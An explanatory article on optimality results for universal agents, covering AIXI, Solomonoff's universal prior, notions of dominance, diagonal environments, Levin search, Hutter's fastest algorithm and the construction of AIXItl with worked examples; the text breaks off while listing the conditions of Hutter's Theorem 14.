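# Optimality and dominance results for universal agents with limited computation

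## What are AIXI and the other ideas on which these results rest?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and learns about them as it acts. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. It combines decision theory, which determines the best action given the right probabilities, with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which derives probabilities from past data alone. No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter constructed a second agent, AIXItl, which a computer could run in principle. He proved it superior, in a special sense, to every agent within given limits of computing time and program length. Understanding this theorem, and later ones about agents with limited computation, requires a few definitions.

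### Agent, environment and value

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as two machines that exchange symbols in cycles. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The observation might be a camera image. The reward is a number, and nonzero rewards can be rare. In a series of chess games, the reward might be 1 at the end of each game the agent wins and 0 at all other times. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history.

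The agent and the environment are both Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so an environment is a program that receives actions and returns observations and rewards. Each machine has a work tape that the other cannot access, so the agent's computation takes place outside the environment. This assumption is harmless for a chess program but restrictive for a robot. The next observation may depend on the whole history, whereas textbook reinforcement learning usually lets it depend only on the latest observation and action. Chance needs no separate treatment because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, as Hutter (2012) points out in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

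The agent also needs a horizon, the last cycle whose reward still counts. An agent with a horizon of one cycle would play chess badly, because the reward arrives only at the end of the game. With an infinite horizon, an agent may postpone its reward for ever. In an example of Hutter's, an agent that works √l days in a row earns l days of holiday, and only the holidays bring reward. If its lifetime is 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 days off. If its lifetime is endless, working a little longer first is always better, so it never takes a holiday. For this and other reasons, Hutter assumes a finite horizon. He also assumes finite sets of actions and observations, and rewards that are never negative. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) instead multiplies future rewards by discount factors that have a finite sum.

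The value of a policy is the reward it collects on average up to the horizon. After some history has passed, only reward from the remaining cycles counts. An agent that has the environment program can find the policy of highest value by a finite search, because finite sets of actions and observations and a finite horizon allow only finitely many policies. The search may be enormous, but the problem is hard in principle only because the agent does not have the program.

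### The universal prior

Solomonoff gives every environment program a weight. A program of n bits gets weight 2^-n, the probability that n tosses of a fair coin produce exactly that program. No valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1. This weighting is called the universal prior, written ξ. It favours simple environments, because short programs describe them, but it gives every computable environment a positive weight.

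Suppose that only two environment programs, of 3 and 5 bits, fit the history so far. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. One cycle remains, and the agent can choose Left or Right (the rest of this example is derived from the definitions). The 3-bit program gives a reward of 1 for Left and 0 for Right, while the 5-bit program gives 0 for Left and 3 for Right. Left scores 1/8 × 1 = 4/32 and Right scores 1/32 × 3 = 3/32, so the agent chooses Left. If the 5-bit program's reward for Right were 5 instead of 3, Right would score 5/32 and the agent would choose it. A simpler program has more weight, but a large enough reward under a less likely program can still change the agent's choice.

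The agent learns by eliminating programs that make false predictions. If it chooses Left and receives nothing, the 3-bit program is eliminated and the 5-bit program holds all the remaining weight. Hutter reports that predictions under ξ converge to the true probabilities in every computable environment. But Leike and Hutter stress that this convergence covers only the actions the agent takes. An agent may stay wrong forever about the consequences of actions it never tries, and this limitation is behind many of the negative results about AIXI.

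### AIXI's rule for choosing an action

In cycle k, with m as the last cycle that counts, AIXI takes the action that the following expression selects:

```
a_k = argmax   Σ    ...  max   Σ    [r_k + ... + r_m] · Σ 2^-length(q)
        a_k  o_k,r_k     a_m o_m,r_m                    q
```

Here a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and q ranges over all programs that output exactly o_1 r_1 to o_m r_m when given the actions a_1 to a_m.

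The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The sum over q is the total weight of one complete course of events, past and future. The bracket is the reward still to come in that course of events. The pair of operators in front of the bracket handles the last cycle. It averages over everything the environment might return after each action, then keeps the best action's score. The same two steps apply to each earlier cycle, back to the present, where the agent needs the best action itself, not just its score.

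Averaging and choosing have to alternate because a later action may depend on what the agent has seen by then. Suppose the first action uncovers a hidden coin and the second is a guess at whether it shows heads or tails, with reward 1 for a correct guess. An agent that chooses its guess after seeing the coin gets 1, while one that had to fix both actions in advance would average 1/2 (derived from the definitions). Hutter compares the scheme with minimax, which chess programs use to alternate between their own best move and the opponent's best reply. AIXI averages over the possible replies instead of assuming the opponent's best one.

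AIXI can also be described more briefly. Each policy has a score, which is the reward it would collect in each environment program that fits the history, multiplied by that program's weight and summed over all such programs. AIXI follows the policy with the highest score. Hutter states that the two formulations give the same actions, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) likewise defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture of all environments. The shorter form matters for agents with limited computation because it compares whole policies, which can be written as programs and run.

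### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI cannot be computed, because it sums over all programs and some of them never produce any output. A program that has run for a million steps without output may produce an observation at the next step, or never, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell the two cases apart. So nobody can work out which programs belong in the sum, or how much weight is still missing from it at a given moment. The infinite number of programs would not be a serious obstacle by itself, because their weights have a finite sum and a long enough list of programs would cover nearly all of it.

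The missing weight can change the decision. In the earlier example with programs of 3 and 5 bits and rewards of 1 and 3, suppose that the 5-bit program produces its output within a second while the 3-bit program needs a year. An approximation that runs both programs will recommend Right for a year and then switch to Left (derived from the definitions). An observer who sees it recommend Right cannot tell whether it will later switch.

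A quantity is limit computable if a computation can make successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, even though nothing signals that they have done so. Hutter describes AIXI's action in this way, which is slightly too strong. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that AIXI itself is not limit computable, although agents that come within any chosen margin of its value are.

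The value of a single policy under the universal prior is also incomputable, for the same reason, but it can be bounded from below if no reward is negative. Each further program that produces output can then only raise the policy's weighted total, so a computation that stops early gives a lower bound on the true total. AIXItl depends on such lower bounds, which is why Hutter requires nonnegative rewards.

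### What "best" can mean

Claims that one agent is better than all others differ in what they compare. Hutter's HeavenHell example illustrates the differences. It has two environments. In one, action 1 in the first cycle leads to reward 1 in every cycle, and action 0 leads to reward 0 forever. In the other, the two actions have the opposite effects. Later actions do not affect the rewards in either environment.

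A policy pointwise dominates a class of policies if it scores at least as well as every member of the class in every environment. No policy pointwise dominates all policies in HeavenHell, because either first action gives up all the reward in one of its two environments. No agent, including AIXI, can pointwise dominate all policies over a set of environments that includes such a pair.

A policy has average dominance over a class of policies if its value, averaged over environments using the prior's weights, is at least as high as that of every policy in the class. Suppose the two HeavenHell programs are 3 and 5 bits long and are the only possible environments. The first action that suits the 3-bit program then has a value of 4/5 of the maximum, and the other action has 1/5 (derived from the definitions). This ranking depends on the weights, and a policy that takes the higher-valued action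 still gets no reward if the 5-bit program is the real environment. AIXI has average dominance over all policies by definition, and Hutter bases an ordering of intelligence on this idea: one policy ranks at least as high as another if its value under the universal prior is at least as high after every possible history. A related score, due to Shane Legg and Hutter, measures a policy's intelligence by its value at the start, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound of that measure.

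Limit dominance compares agents only after unlimited interaction, and the result depends heavily on how they are compared. A policy is self-optimising if its average reward per cycle approaches the best achievable in whatever environment it meets, as its lifetime grows. HeavenHell rules out this guarantee too, because an agent can never recover from one wrong action. A less demanding criterion evaluates the agent only from its current situation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a strong version, under which the agent's behaviour converges, with probability 1, to optimal behaviour in every computable environment. An agent in the hell of HeavenHell meets this criterion because all its actions are now equally good (derived from the definitions).

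Optimality in the limit also doesn't determine when the good behaviour begins. In another of Hutter's examples, only one of N actions brings reward, and any policy may need N−1 failed attempts before it finds that action. If the actions are 20-bit passwords, N is about a million. A policy that tries them all in turn is perfect in the limit but may earn no reward in any lifetime of practical interest.

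The word "dominates" has another meaning in probability theory, where one distribution dominates another if it gives every outcome at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. The universal prior dominates every computable environment in this sense because the prior is a sum with no negative terms, and the environment's own contribution is one of them. For a program of 5 bits the fraction is 1/32. For pure prediction, Solomonoff derived from this that the squared prediction errors, added up over an infinite future, have a finite expected total, roughly proportional to the length of the shortest program for the true probabilities. For agents that act, Hutter finds no comparable bound on lost reward. HeavenHell shows why, since the prior dominates both environments and the agent can still go to hell in the first cycle. Drawing conclusions about reward from dominance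 between distributions requires further assumptions.

Pareto optimality, a term from economics, is weaker than any kind of dominance over all policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal because it has the highest possible weighted average across environments, and every environment has positive weight. A policy that did better than AIXI in one environment and no worse in the rest would have a higher average, which is impossible (derived from the definitions). Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the condition doesn't rule out any of them.

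### Three limits, and what a proof about a program is

To turn AIXI into something a computer can run, Hutter limits the candidate programs. The time bound t is the maximum number of steps a program may take in each cycle, though it may keep intermediate results on its work tape for later use. The length bound l is the program's maximum size in bits. There are about a million candidates when l = 20 and about a billion when l = 30.

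These two bounds make it possible to run every candidate, because the list is finite and a program that has produced nothing after t steps can be stopped. Scoring the candidates is still a problem. A policy's value under the universal prior is an average over environment programs with no limit on time or length, so it is incomputable however small the policy is. AIXItl therefore has each candidate output an estimate of its own future reward along with its action, and admits only candidates with a proof that the estimate is never too high.

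The proof in question is formal, meaning that it is a sequence of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule of inference. A computer can check it line by line without understanding the subject. Formal logic can also describe the steps of a Turing machine, so a sentence like "on every possible history, this program's estimate is at most its true value" can be written as a formula, and for some programs that formula has a proof. The easiest case is a program that always estimates 0. Rewards are never negative, so the estimate cannot exceed the true value, and the proof is short even though nobody can compute that value. Testing could not replace the proof, because two actions and two possible responses already give more than a million histories of ten cycles, and a tester would have no true values to compare the estimates with.

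The proof bound l_P limits the length of these proofs, because a search through all possible proofs would never end. A computer can go through every string of l_P bits and keep the valid proofs. Hutter takes l_P to be much larger than l, since a proof about a program has to mention the program. If a program's estimates are correct on every history but there is no proof of this, or only one longer than l_P, the program is left out of the comparison, however well it would have acted.

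## Can an agent be the best of all agents that have the same computing time?

No computable agent can be the best in every environment, even among agents with the same computing time. HeavenHell already shows this, but only through a single irreversible choice. In a second construction, which has no such trap, a better action is available in every cycle and the agent never takes it.

### An environment that contains a copy of the agent

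Suppose the agent has two actions, Left and Right. Because the agent is computable, an environment program can include a copy of the agent's program. In each cycle, the environment runs this copy on the history so far to find the action the agent is about to take. It then returns a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other, so the agent always receives 0. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, use this environment in a diagonal argument about computable agents, and credit the idea to Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006).

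One example is an agent that starts with Left, then repeats its last action if that action was rewarded and switches otherwise. In its diagonal environment, it alternates between Left and Right and earns nothing. Its opposite applies the same rule to its own history but takes the other action. In the first cycle the rule gives Left, so the opposite takes Right and earns 1. Because Right was rewarded, the rule then gives Right, so the opposite takes Left and earns 1 again. This pattern continues forever (derived from the definitions).

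The opposite is the same program with the names of the two actions exchanged, so it needs no more time than the agent. For each agent in a class with a given computing time, the class therefore contains another that beats it by the widest possible margin in some environment. Unlimited interaction doesn't help either. Lattimore and Hutter call a policy weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every environment of a class. In the diagonal environment the shortfall is 1 in every cycle, so no computable policy meets this criterion for the class of all computable environments.

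Comparing the agent only with rivals that have less time would not help. A program that tosses a fair coin in each cycle needs almost no time, and it earns 1/2 per cycle on average in the diagonal environment of any deterministic agent, because the rewarded action does not depend on the coin (derived from the definitions). The agent itself earns 0 there, however much time it has.

Limiting the environments' computing time does help, because the diagonal environment cannot be much faster than the agent. A program for this environment can be used to find the agent's next action by checking which action brings no reward. A much faster environment program would therefore give a much faster program for the agent's policy (derived from the definitions). If the agent uses the fastest program for its policy, and every environment in the class must respond in far fewer steps than the agent takes,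 the class excludes its diagonal environment. An agent may still match all rivals in the long run if both the rivals and the environments have less time than it has and no environment is a trap such as HeavenHell.

Choosing at random gives an agent only limited protection, because the environment can calculate the probability of each action and reward the least likely one. With two actions, an agent that takes Left with probability 0.7 then receives an average reward of 0.3 per cycle, and no agent can average more than 1/2 in the environment built against it. With ten actions the limit falls to 1/10. A deterministic rival that makes the same calculation and takes the rewarded action still receives 1 in every cycle (derived from the definitions). Legg describes this construction for programs that predict sequences, and notes that a program can estimate the probabilities to any desired accuracy,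 though this may take a great deal of simulation. The environment can also cause harm instead of withholding a reward, so the construction limits proofs of safety too.

The argument fails for incomputable agents, because no environment program can contain a copy of one. Lattimore and Hutter constructed an incomputable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, for some ways of discounting future rewards. They also proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong version of the criterion, which requires the shortfall itself, not just its average, to shrink to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, achieved the strong version for agents with a bounded horizon, in all computable probabilistic environments. Their agent is more likely to explore when it expects exploration to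 reduce its uncertainty about which environment it is in. The diagonal argument for randomised agents implies that this agent is also incomputable (derived from the definitions).

The diagonal argument does not rule out average dominance. If the shortest program for a policy is 1,000 bits long, the shortest program for its diagonal environment is about as long. The universal prior gives that program a weight of about 2^-1000, so total failure in that environment hardly changes the policy's average value. Only finitely many programs fit within a length bound, so one of them must have the highest average value, even though these values are incomputable (derived from the definitions).

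### How complex a powerful predictor has to be

Legg showed that the diagonal environment can be quite simple, which weakens the objection that it is too contrived to matter. He studied predictors, which are programs that read the first n bits of an infinite sequence and guess the next bit. He allowed them unlimited time and memory. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it, and the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

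For any computable predictor, Legg builds a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the prediction. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor and a short, fixed piece of extra code, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must be at least about n bits long. If it were much shorter, the sequence built from it would have complexity below n, and the predictor would fail to learn it.

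Predictors of roughly this minimum length exist. Legg's example stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that generate infinite sequences. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have produced enough output, then predicts using the first one that agrees with the data. Once the data are long enough, only the h programs that run forever can produce enough output, and the predictor makes no more errors. For n = 1,000, Legg's encoding of h takes about 1,021 bits. No program can calculate h for every n, because a predictor could then use that program and store only n, which takes far fewer than n bits to write down, and so be shorter than the minimum (derived from Legg's theorems).

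Legg's third result is that, in any consistent formal system, for every n above some threshold, nobody can prove that a predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n, even when it does. Suppose such a proof existed for n = 1,000,000. A program could then search through all proofs in order and output the first predictor proven to learn all these sequences. The program would consist of a fixed part and the number n, which takes at most 30 bits in Legg's encoding. It would thus be a very short description of a predictor whose shortest description is about a million bits long, which is impossible. For reasonable choices of formal system and machine, Legg puts the threshold on the order of 1,000 bits.

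He applies both limits to reward-maximising agents, arguing that such an agent has to predict its rewards. Very powerful computable agents must then be complex, and beyond some level they cannot be identified mathematically. AIXItl does not need proofs of this kind, because even a very weak program can be a valid approximation.

The sequences behind these limits also take extremely long to compute. Legg proved that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2^n steps to generate, for all large n. Given n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. At n = 20, that is about 2 million programs for about 2 million steps each, or roughly 4.4 trillion steps to predict one bit (derived from Legg's construction). The predictor can be short because it runs for far longer than the programs it predicts. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016)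 found a similar gap in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. Their method predicts sequences from probability laws that a program can estimate in polynomial time, but the method itself does not run in polynomial time. Legg concluded that a realistic theory would probably have to restrict both the predictors and the sequences, and expected the analysis to be much harder.

### Levin search

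The best-known positive results concern search problems, in which an answer may be hard to find but is quick to check. One example is assigning true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the formula is true. In 1973 Leonid Levin stated that every search problem has an algorithm that is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor and an additional term polynomial in the input length. According to *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011), he gave no indication of how to achieve this.

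The method now known as Levin search can find an answer without anyone knowing in advance which program will produce it. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of l bits a 2^-l share of the computing time. Whenever a program outputs a candidate answer, the search checks it and stops if it is correct. Suppose a 20-bit program can find the answer in 1,000 steps. It receives one of every 2^20 steps, so the search finishes within about 2^20 × 1,000, or 1.05 billion, steps, plus the time for checking.

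This would take about one second on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, warns that Levin search may be extremely slow even when a program of about 10 bytes solves the problem quickly. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so if the program again takes 1,000 steps, the bound on the search time works out to about 38 billion years on the same computer.

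A better method probably cannot avoid this exponential slowdown. Trevisan showed that the slowdown cannot be polynomial in the length of the rival program unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. The proof uses the fact that for any formula that has a solution, there is a program that contains the solution and outputs it almost at once. This program is about as long as the formula, so a search whose slowdown was polynomial in program length would solve every solvable formula in polynomial time.

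Levin search also needs a quick way to check a candidate solution, which an agent in an unknown environment lacks. The agent cannot test whether a policy will bring the most reward before following it. Hutter lists reinforcement learning among the problems that Levin search cannot handle.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces the check with a proof. He starts from a program p\* that computes some function correctly but perhaps slowly. His algorithm, M, computes the same function and competes with every program p for which a formal proof establishes two facts: p gives the same output as p\* on every input, and its running time on an input x never exceeds some bound t_p(x). Hutter proved that

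```
time of M on x  ≤  5 · t_p(x)  +  d_p · (time to compute t_p(x))  +  c_p

d_p = 40 · 2^(length(p) + length(t_p))
c_p = 40 · 2^(length(proof) + 1) · O(length(proof)^2)
```

M runs three processes in parallel. The first gets 10% of the computing time, goes through all proofs and lists every pair of a program and a time bound that has a valid proof. The second also gets 10%. It calculates the listed bounds for the given input, dividing its time among them as Levin search does, and keeps track of the program with the lowest bound so far. The third gets the remaining 80% and runs whichever program currently has the lowest bound, first for 1 step, then from the beginning for 2 steps, then again from the beginning for 4, and so on until a run finishes.

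The factor of 5 comes from these restarts and from the third process's 80% share of the time. The limit on the successful run is at most twice the program's time bound, and all earlier runs together take about as long again, so the runs take up to about four times the bound. Dividing by 80% gives five times the bound. The term with d_p covers calculating the time bound, and c_p covers searching for the proof.

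Neither constant depends on the input, so for large enough inputs the factor of 5 matters most. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n^3 steps, and a known faster method takes a multiple of n^2.81. If an undiscovered method takes a multiple of n^2 log n steps and has the required proof, M is already at most about five times slower than that method on large matrices. But the constants are enormous, as Hutter acknowledges. A proof of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, would make c_p about 10^36 steps even if the unspecified factor in the O term were 1 (derived from the formula). When M processes many inputs, it can save its progress through the proofs, so it spends the c_p steps only once.

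The exponential overhead is hard to avoid here too. Trevisan's programs with built-in solutions have short proofs that any answer they give is correct, so an additive term polynomial in the lengths of the program and its proof would imply P = NP.

Hutter argues that requiring a proof is often a weak restriction in practice, because people who design an algorithm for a well-specified problem usually prove that it works and often prove a time bound too. Some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, have correct programs but no good time bound that is easy to compute. M can then use a program's actual running time as the bound, but this raises the factor from 5 to 5 + d_p. The theorem does not help with poorly specified problems.

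M is not in the class of programs it competes with. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that the formal system cannot prove that M computes the same function as p\*. If it could, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Hutter therefore has to argue for M from outside the system.

Applied to an agent, M would speed up a policy already written as a program. It would produce the same actions as that policy and so earn the same rewards, apart from any effect of answering sooner, so it cannot turn a poor policy into a good one. It also cannot run AIXI, because no program computes AIXI's actions. Both points follow from the definitions.

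### Problems with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some computable functions have no fastest program. For every program that computes such a function, there is another that is faster on all but finitely many inputs. The speedup can be very large, for example from 2^s steps to s steps.

Blum's theorem also applies to M, so for such a function some program is faster than M by more than any constant factor. That program cannot have a correctness proof. If it had one, M could use the program's actual running time as the bound and would be slower by at most a constant factor and a constant number of steps (derived from the two theorems). Hutter concludes that the restriction to provable programs is essential. M is close to the fastest program that has a correctness proof, but faster programs without one may exist. Levin search doesn't need correctness proofs because it checks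 each answer, but its guarantee includes the time spent checking.

Even where these guarantees hold, "optimal up to a constant" compares an algorithm with one rival at a time, and no single constant covers every rival. In Levin search, the constant is about a million for a 20-bit rival and about a billion for a 30-bit one. If rivals are limited to l bits, however, the factor 2^l covers them all. AIXItl relies on such a length bound, and Hutter gives its computing time as order t · 2^l.

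## How does AIXItl work, and what does its optimality theorem say?

Hutter wanted a computable agent at least as good as every program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per cycle, and he was willing to let it use about 2^l times as much computing time as those programs. He first tried an agent that considers only short and fast environment programs, but found the result too weak. He then built AIXItl by limiting the agent to short and fast policies instead.

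### The rejected attempt: a time-bounded prior

The time-bounded prior resembles the universal prior but leaves out every environment program beyond the limits:

```
ξ_tl(events | actions)  =   Σ  2^-length(ρ) · ρ(events | actions)
                            ρ
```

The events are a series of observations and rewards, and ρ ranges over the probability laws that a program of at most l bits can compute in at most t steps. As t and l grow, the sum approaches the universal prior. An agent that uses the sum for finite t and l as its prior plans as AIXI does, but considers fewer possible environments.

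Many problems fit within such limits. In classification, for instance, the law that generates the examples is often simple. A strong opponent in a strategic game or the chemistry of biomolecules may be much harder to simulate. When the true environment fits within the limits, Hutter expects the agent to outperform every agent that plans in the same way but uses only one of the bounded laws.

The agent is computable but slow. It has to run about 2^l programs to find the probability of a single course of events, and it has to consider every possible course of events up to its horizon to plan. With A actions, B possible responses and h cycles to go, there are (A·B)^h possible courses, so each cycle takes on the order of (A·B)^h · 2^l · t steps. A planner that already knows the environment's law and searches as exhaustively takes about (A·B)^h · t steps. The time-bounded agent therefore takes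 about 2^l times as long as this planner, which is the kind of result Hutter was looking for.

He rejected it because exhaustive planners are weak rivals. In chess, suppose that each player always has 30 legal moves and that a planner examines one position per step. Two moves by each player lead to 30^4 = 810,000 positions, so a planner with a million steps per move can look no further ahead. Practical chess programs discard most lines early and play far better in the same time. The time-bounded agent is not guaranteed to play as well as they do. Hutter calls the agent practically useless even if the factor 2^l did not matter.

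The result is less weak for predicting the next bit of a sequence, because looking one step ahead requires almost no planning. The rivals then include all predictors of up to l bits that take up to t/2 steps and start each calculation from scratch. This excludes programs that reuse earlier work, as a chess program can do with its analysis of the previous move. Hutter calls such programs incremental, and doubts that any AI system of practical interest is non-incremental. In a shorter paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, he concludes that time-limited versions of the universal prior are suitable for sequence prediction but fail for AIXI.

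### Programs that estimate their own value

AIXItl's candidates are all programs within the limits, whether they plan exhaustively, follow a fixed rule or learn from experience, and they may be incremental. In each cycle AIXItl runs the candidates and takes the action of the one with the best output. Hutter calls this a "best vote", in contrast to the weighted vote among environment laws in his first attempt. Running all programs was already a familiar idea, and he regards the rule for recognising the best one as his main contribution.

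The ideal score for a candidate p, after a history h, would be its value under the full universal prior:

```
V(p, h)  =   Σ  2^-length(q) · (r_k + ... + r_m)
             q
```

Here q ranges over all environment programs, of any length and running time, that fit the history. The rewards r_k to r_m are those q returns if p chooses every action from the current cycle k to the last cycle m.

This value is a weighted total. Dividing it by the combined weight of all programs that fit the history would give an expected reward. Hutter leaves out the division because the divisor is the same for every candidate and cannot change their order. Dividing would also prevent the value from being bounded from below in this way, because the total and the divisor can both be larger than they appear at any given moment, and a lower bound on each does not give a lower bound on their quotient (derived from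 the definitions).

Since nobody can compute V, AIXItl compares the candidates' own estimates of it. A candidate's estimate, w_k, is its claim, and AIXItl follows the candidate with the highest claim. Without a further condition, this rule would be easy to exploit. A program that always claimed a billion would control every action, however badly it acted. Hutter therefore requires candidates to be valid approximations:

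```
VA(p):   w_k(h) ≤ V(p, h)   for every cycle k and every history h
```

The condition forbids only claims that are too high, so a program that always claims 0 satisfies it whether it acts perfectly or at random. The condition also applies to every history, including those that would never occur if p had chosen every action.

Such histories matter because AIXItl may follow a different candidate in each cycle. A candidate that would have gone Left in the first cycle may have to continue from a history in which AIXItl went Right. AIXItl therefore gives every candidate the full record of the actions AIXItl took. Hutter considered comparing only candidates whose past choices match the record, but a candidate that would have acted differently earlier may still be the best one now.

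AIXItl admits a candidate only if a proof of VA(p) exists within the length limit l_P. A candidate could instead check its own claim in each cycle, either by constructing a proof for the current history or by calculating the claim in a way that makes it safe. It would claim 0 whenever it failed to justify its estimate. Hutter points out that this is a special case of the original scheme, because it can be proved from the program's code that it never outputs an unjustified claim.

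### How a program can justify a high claim

Hutter shows that, given enough time, valid claims can come as close as desired to the highest value of any policy. This matters because proofs of VA would be of little use if only programs with very low claims had them.

One such program runs environment programs in parallel for a fixed number of steps. For each plan of action, it finds the environment programs that have reproduced the history and responded to the plan up to the last cycle, and adds up their weighted rewards. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest total and outputs that total as its claim. If it keeps to the plan in later cycles, its true value is at least as high as the claim, because environment programs not yet counted can only add to the total (this argument is derived from the definitions). The proof covers every history with one general argument about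 the code.

With more steps, the program counts more environment programs, and its claimed values approach the value of AIXI. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy may vary between cycles. Hutter sees no difficulty in this, since AIXItl can switch programs at any time. The convergence of claimed values does not settle whether AIXItl's behaviour also approaches AIXI's.

This method works only if rewards are never negative. Suppose a program has counted a 3-bit environment program with a reward of 1, for a total of 1/8. If a 10-bit environment program that it has not yet counted returns a reward of −1,000, the true total is 1/8 − 1,000/1,024, or about −0.85. The claim of 1/8 would be far too high, and however long the program ran, it could not rule out another such environment program (derived from the definitions).

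Adding a constant to every reward would remove the negative ones, but it could change which policy is best. Some environment programs stop producing output after certain actions and contribute nothing to the value of a policy that takes those actions. Raising every reward by 1,000 would therefore favor policies that keep these programs running over policies that stop them (derived from the definitions).

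### The nine steps

Hutter's algorithm has a setup phase, which takes place once, and a loop that repeats in every cycle.

1. Create all binary strings of length l_P and read each one as a possible proof. Keep every program p for which some string is a valid proof of VA(p).
2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. Put a time limit on the remaining programs. If a program outputs a claim and an action within t steps of a cycle, leave its output unchanged. Otherwise stop it, set its claim to 0 and give it an arbitrary action.
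4. Start the first cycle.
5. Run all these programs on the history so far. Each program continues from its own earlier work, and its output goes to a separate tape, so the environment does not receive it.
6. Select the program with the highest claim.
7. Output that program's action.
8. Receive the observation and reward from the environment.
9. Begin the next cycle and return to step 5.

The proof search does not depend on the environment, so AIXItl can complete it before the first action. AIXItl checks proofs, runs programs and compares numbers, each of which a computer can do in a limited time. It never calculates a program's true value.

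The versions of the algorithm differ slightly in step 3. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* assigns a claim of 0 to any program that exceeds the time limit, as does the later version above. The shorter paper assigns −∞. With a claim of 0, a program that ran out of time can tie with one that finished and claimed 0, and its arbitrary action might then be selected. A claim of −∞ prevents this (derived from the algorithms). It would also remain valid if rewards could be negative, though the problem with justifying higher claims would remain.

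### A selection among three programs

A small example shows how the selection works (all of it is derived from the definitions). Take the earlier pair of environment programs, of 3 and 5 bits, as the only possible environments, but with two cycles instead of one. In each cycle, the 3-bit program gives a reward of 1 for Left and 0 for Right. The 5-bit program gives 0 for Left and 3 for Right. Three candidates have passed the proof search:

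- A always goes Left.
- B always goes Right.
- C goes Left first. If that brings a reward it goes Left again, and otherwise it goes Right.

Before the first action, A's true value is 2 × 1/8 = 8/32, because it collects two rewards of 1 in the 3-bit environment and nothing in the other. B's value is 6 × 1/32 = 6/32. C collects 2 in the 3-bit environment and 3 in the 5-bit one, so its value is 8/32 + 3/32 = 11/32.

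The real environment is the 5-bit program. The table gives each candidate's claim, with its true value in brackets.

| Candidate | Claim in cycle 1 | Claim in cycle 2, after Left and no reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8/32 (8/32) | 0 (0) |
| B | 5/32 (6/32) | 3/32 (3/32) |
| C | 10/32 (11/32) | 2/32 (3/32) |

In the first cycle C has the highest claim, so AIXItl goes Left and receives nothing. This eliminates the 3-bit environment program. In the second cycle B has the highest claim, so AIXItl goes Right and receives 3. B would also have gone Right in the first cycle, but it can still make a valid claim from the history that C's action produced.

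The claims are lower in the second cycle because less reward remains and because the environment programs that fit the history have less combined weight. AIXItl compares claims only within a cycle, so the drop does no harm. Adding all the other programs in the universal prior would not invalidate the claims, since programs with nonnegative rewards can only raise the true values.

A fourth program that always claimed a value of 1,000 would not pass the proof search. No policy in this example has a value above 11/32, so the claim is false, and a sound formal system has no proof of a false statement.

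The time limit in step 3 can make a program's claim too high, even when VA has been proved for that program. Suppose C needs more than t steps in the second cycle whenever the first action brought no reward. AIXItl would then stop C and assign it an arbitrary action, perhaps Left. This lowers C's value at the start to 8/32, but its claim in the first cycle is still 10/32, because the proof of VA(C) assumes unlimited time. Requiring a proof about the time-limited version of C would solve this. The problem does not arise for programs that always finish within t steps, and Hutter's theorem compares AIXItl only with such programs.

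### The order by claims and the theorem

Section 6 of Hutter's paper ranks programs by their claims. In his Definition 13, a program p is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than a program p' if its claim is at least as high in every cycle and after every history:

```
p ≥c p'   if and only if   w_k(h) ≥ w'_k(h)   for every cycle k and every history h
```

Hutter's earlier ordering of intelligence has the same form but compares the true values V. He describes the order by claims as an approximation to it that can be useful in practice, because claims, unlike values, are computable. If p does not rank at least as high as p', a computer can detect this by running both programs on one history after another until it finds one where p's claim is lower. No such search can confirm that p ranks at least as high, because there is always another history to try.

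The order is partial, so some pairs of programs have no ranking. In the example above, C has a higher claim than B in the first cycle and a lower one in the second, so neither ranks above the other.

Definition 13 does not include the VA condition, so if it were applied to all programs, those with the most exaggerated claims would rank highest. When only valid approximations are compared, a program must both act well and be able to justify its actions with a high claim to rank high.

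Theorem 14 covers every program p that meets three conditions:

- p has a length of at most l bits.
- p takes at most t steps per cycle.
- There is a proof of VA(p) of length at most l_P.

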